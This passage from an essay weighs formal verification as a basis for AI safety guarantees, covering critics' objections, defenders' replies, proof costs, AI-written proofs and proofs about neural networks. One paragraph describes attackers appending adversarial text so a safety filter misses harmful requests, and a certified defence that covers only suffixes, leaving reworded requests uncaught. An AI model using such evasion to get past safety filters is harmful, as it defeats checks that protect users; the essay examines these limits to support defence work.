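The fifth limit is that someone can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser without knowing whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. The user of a chatbot on a distant server has even less evidence of a match. Dickson concludes that such proofs require continuous physical inspection, and he doubts that AI companies would agree to it.

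His first and fifth points are the strongest. The second depends on what people want to prove. In a comment published with the essay, a reader objects that the proposals addressed narrower questions than whether a given DNA sequence is harmful. For example, a synthesiser could refuse to make the pathogens on a list, or refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a biosafety authority. Neither rule requires simulating a body. Engineers would have to prove that the machine follows the rule, while people would judge which sequences are dangerous. The first rule could still let through a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, and the second could let through one that was signed by mistake.

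Dickson also writes that supporters mostly seek failure rates of zero. That is a fair reading of Tegmark and Omohundro, but Dalrymple's group explicitly allows upper bounds on the probability of harm. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he liked formal verification and wanted a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers claimed too much for it. Dickson expects verified software to make cars, drones and power plants safer.

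### The defenders' replies

One reply is to use a more conservative model, which makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the machine less useful. The hospital can require a proof that covers every half-life from 2 to 24 hours. At 24 hours, a dose of 1 mg every hour would build up to about 35 mg, so the hourly dose has to fall to 0.28 mg to stay under 10 mg. A typical patient would then have at most 1.8 mg in the body instead of 6.3 mg, and the lower amount may not stop the pain.

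Physical limits sometimes give a better result. A pump with a 5 mg syringe can't deliver more than 5 mg, whatever its software does. That dose is safe for a patient who starts with none of the drug, even if the body removes none of it. A nurse then has to examine the patient before refilling the syringe. A strong guarantee therefore doesn't always require a precise simulation, though this one depends on the nurse doing the check.

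Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a half-life outside the range, the verifier can allow for that in its result. But that figure has to be a statistical estimate from the records of earlier patients, of the kind Hibbard recommends, and the guarantee can't be more reliable than the estimate.

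The group answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference is weak, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can revise it along the way, while a verifier has to account for everything the AI might do. The AI's own model might also be inside a neural network that nobody can read.

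The group's best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Relying on tests means assuming that later conditions will resemble the test conditions. Still, tests in the real world can reveal things the modellers never considered, which is a good reason to use both tests and proofs. A trial on real patients might expose the problem with failing kidneys even if nobody had thought of kidneys, whereas no proof based on a four-hour half-life could.

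In comments on the LessWrong forum, Omohundro makes a more ambitious claim, arguing from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. By this theorem, which is different from the incompleteness theorems, a statement has a proof if it holds in every possible situation that satisfies the axioms. The theorem does not guarantee that the axioms include the facts on which safety depends. A particular patient may in fact stay below 10 mg, but if the axioms don't fix the half-life, they also allow patients who exceed 10 mg, so there is no proof that this patient will stay below it. Someone would have to measure the half-life and add it to the axioms.

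Defenders also point to narrow tasks. Dalrymple's group notes that engineers routinely write specifications for controllers, such as limits on the probability that a robot collides with something. Some supporters suggest robots that install solar panels and speak to people only through a fixed script. They accept that guarantees for general-purpose chatbots may be out of reach for now.

For example, a chatbot might be required never to give harmful advice, but whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. The group considers requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a way to identify its beliefs. So the reply about narrow tasks is sound, but it does not cover the general-purpose systems that caused much of the concern.

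ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* is more hopeful. It expresses the belief that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. ARIA gives this belief as a reason to start work on such models, which would cover far more than engineers have modelled so far.

### What proofs used to cost

The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, was long the standard example of how much work it takes to verify software. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. The proof had about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of code, or 23 for each line. It took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took about two.

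Testing had found 16 faults in seL4's C code, and the verification found another 144. But the proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. It also did not cover timing. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, in which a program learns another program's secrets from how long certain operations take. A kernel can meet a specification like seL4's even on a processor that allows these attacks.

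### What AI has changed

Language models now write many proofs of this kind. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Most of these programs were far smaller than a kernel, and the models did not have to write the specifications. The tests are a year old, so the best models of late 2026 probably do better.

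Progress in mathematics has been more striking. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model not yet available to the public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean. The collection includes research-level results, one of them about where the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, cannot be zero. OpenAI warned that the results without formal versions could contain errors.

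Pure mathematics is a favourable case for proof because it has no world-model gap. A version of the specification gap remains, because the formal statement may not match the claim in the manuscript. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which a reader would ordinarily consider false. Even when Lean has checked every step of a proof, a person still has to read the formal statement to see whether it means what was intended.

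### Proofs about neural networks

Proofs about neural networks are harder because nobody wrote the network's calculations as a program with a reason for each step. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and replace a negative one with zero (off). With 300 such units, there are 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of on and off, so a verifier has to rule out combinations in groups.

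Guy Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for networks of 300 units each, built for an experimental system that warns aircraft of collisions. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. In 2022, the annual competition for such verifiers included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The verifiers had to determine whether slight changes to an image, sometimes to a single pixel, could change the classifier's answer.

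Even these proofs depend on a description of the hardware. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found slightly altered images that a network misclassified, although a verifier had certified the network against such changes. The verifier had assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

One can prove something about a much larger network by treating it as a black box. Aounon Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered attackers who add a string of text to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. Their defence is simple:

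1. Check the whole request with the filter.
2. Remove the last token (a word or part of one) and check again, then remove two, and so on up to 20.
3. Block the request if the filter objects to any version.

The defence runs its filter on the request and on versions of it with up to 20 tokens removed from the end. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a request that the filter would have blocked, one of these versions is the original request, so the defence blocks it. This proof is equally short for a network of any size. When the filter was Llama 2, a language model whose smallest version has seven billion parameters, the method was certain to catch 92 per cent of the harmful requests in the test, and it let through 94 per cent of the harmless ones. But the guarantee covers only text added at the end, so an attacker who rewords the request may still get past the filter.

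Proofs about what a language model does internally are far more limited. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for tiny networks with the same basic design as language models. The networks had one layer and did one task, picking the largest number from a short list.

Another option is to replace the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated method that turned what a network had learned about adding numbers into a Python program. A proof in Dafny then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. He also argued that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. None of these results bounds how often a large language model will act harmfully,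 so such a law would require a guarantee that nobody has yet shown how to provide.

### What cheaper proofs can and cannot fix

Proofs that are easy to produce remove much of the labour that limited verification to small and important programs. They also make it practical to prove a program again after every change, which matters for systems that rewrite themselves. Verification can cover more conditions and more kinds of failure without adding years of work.

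AIs can even help with specifications. Before installing the pump, the hospital could ask an AI to prove that no patient ever receives more than 6 mg in any sixty minutes. The proof would fail, and the AI would find the two doses given at 1.59 and 2.00 as a counterexample. But someone has to think of the question, and if an AI suggests questions, people still have to decide which ones matter.

Even if proofs were easier to produce, they wouldn't supply facts about the world. Someone would still have to take blood samples to find a drug's half-life in a patient, or inspect a machine to confirm that it matches its description. Better methods of producing proofs also don't help when the required proof does not exist, as when a formal system would have to prove its own soundness schema.

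As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work. The most abstract specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the program. Even if an AI could write the 200,000 lines of proof, someone would still have to read the specification and judge whether it describes a kernel that people can safely use.
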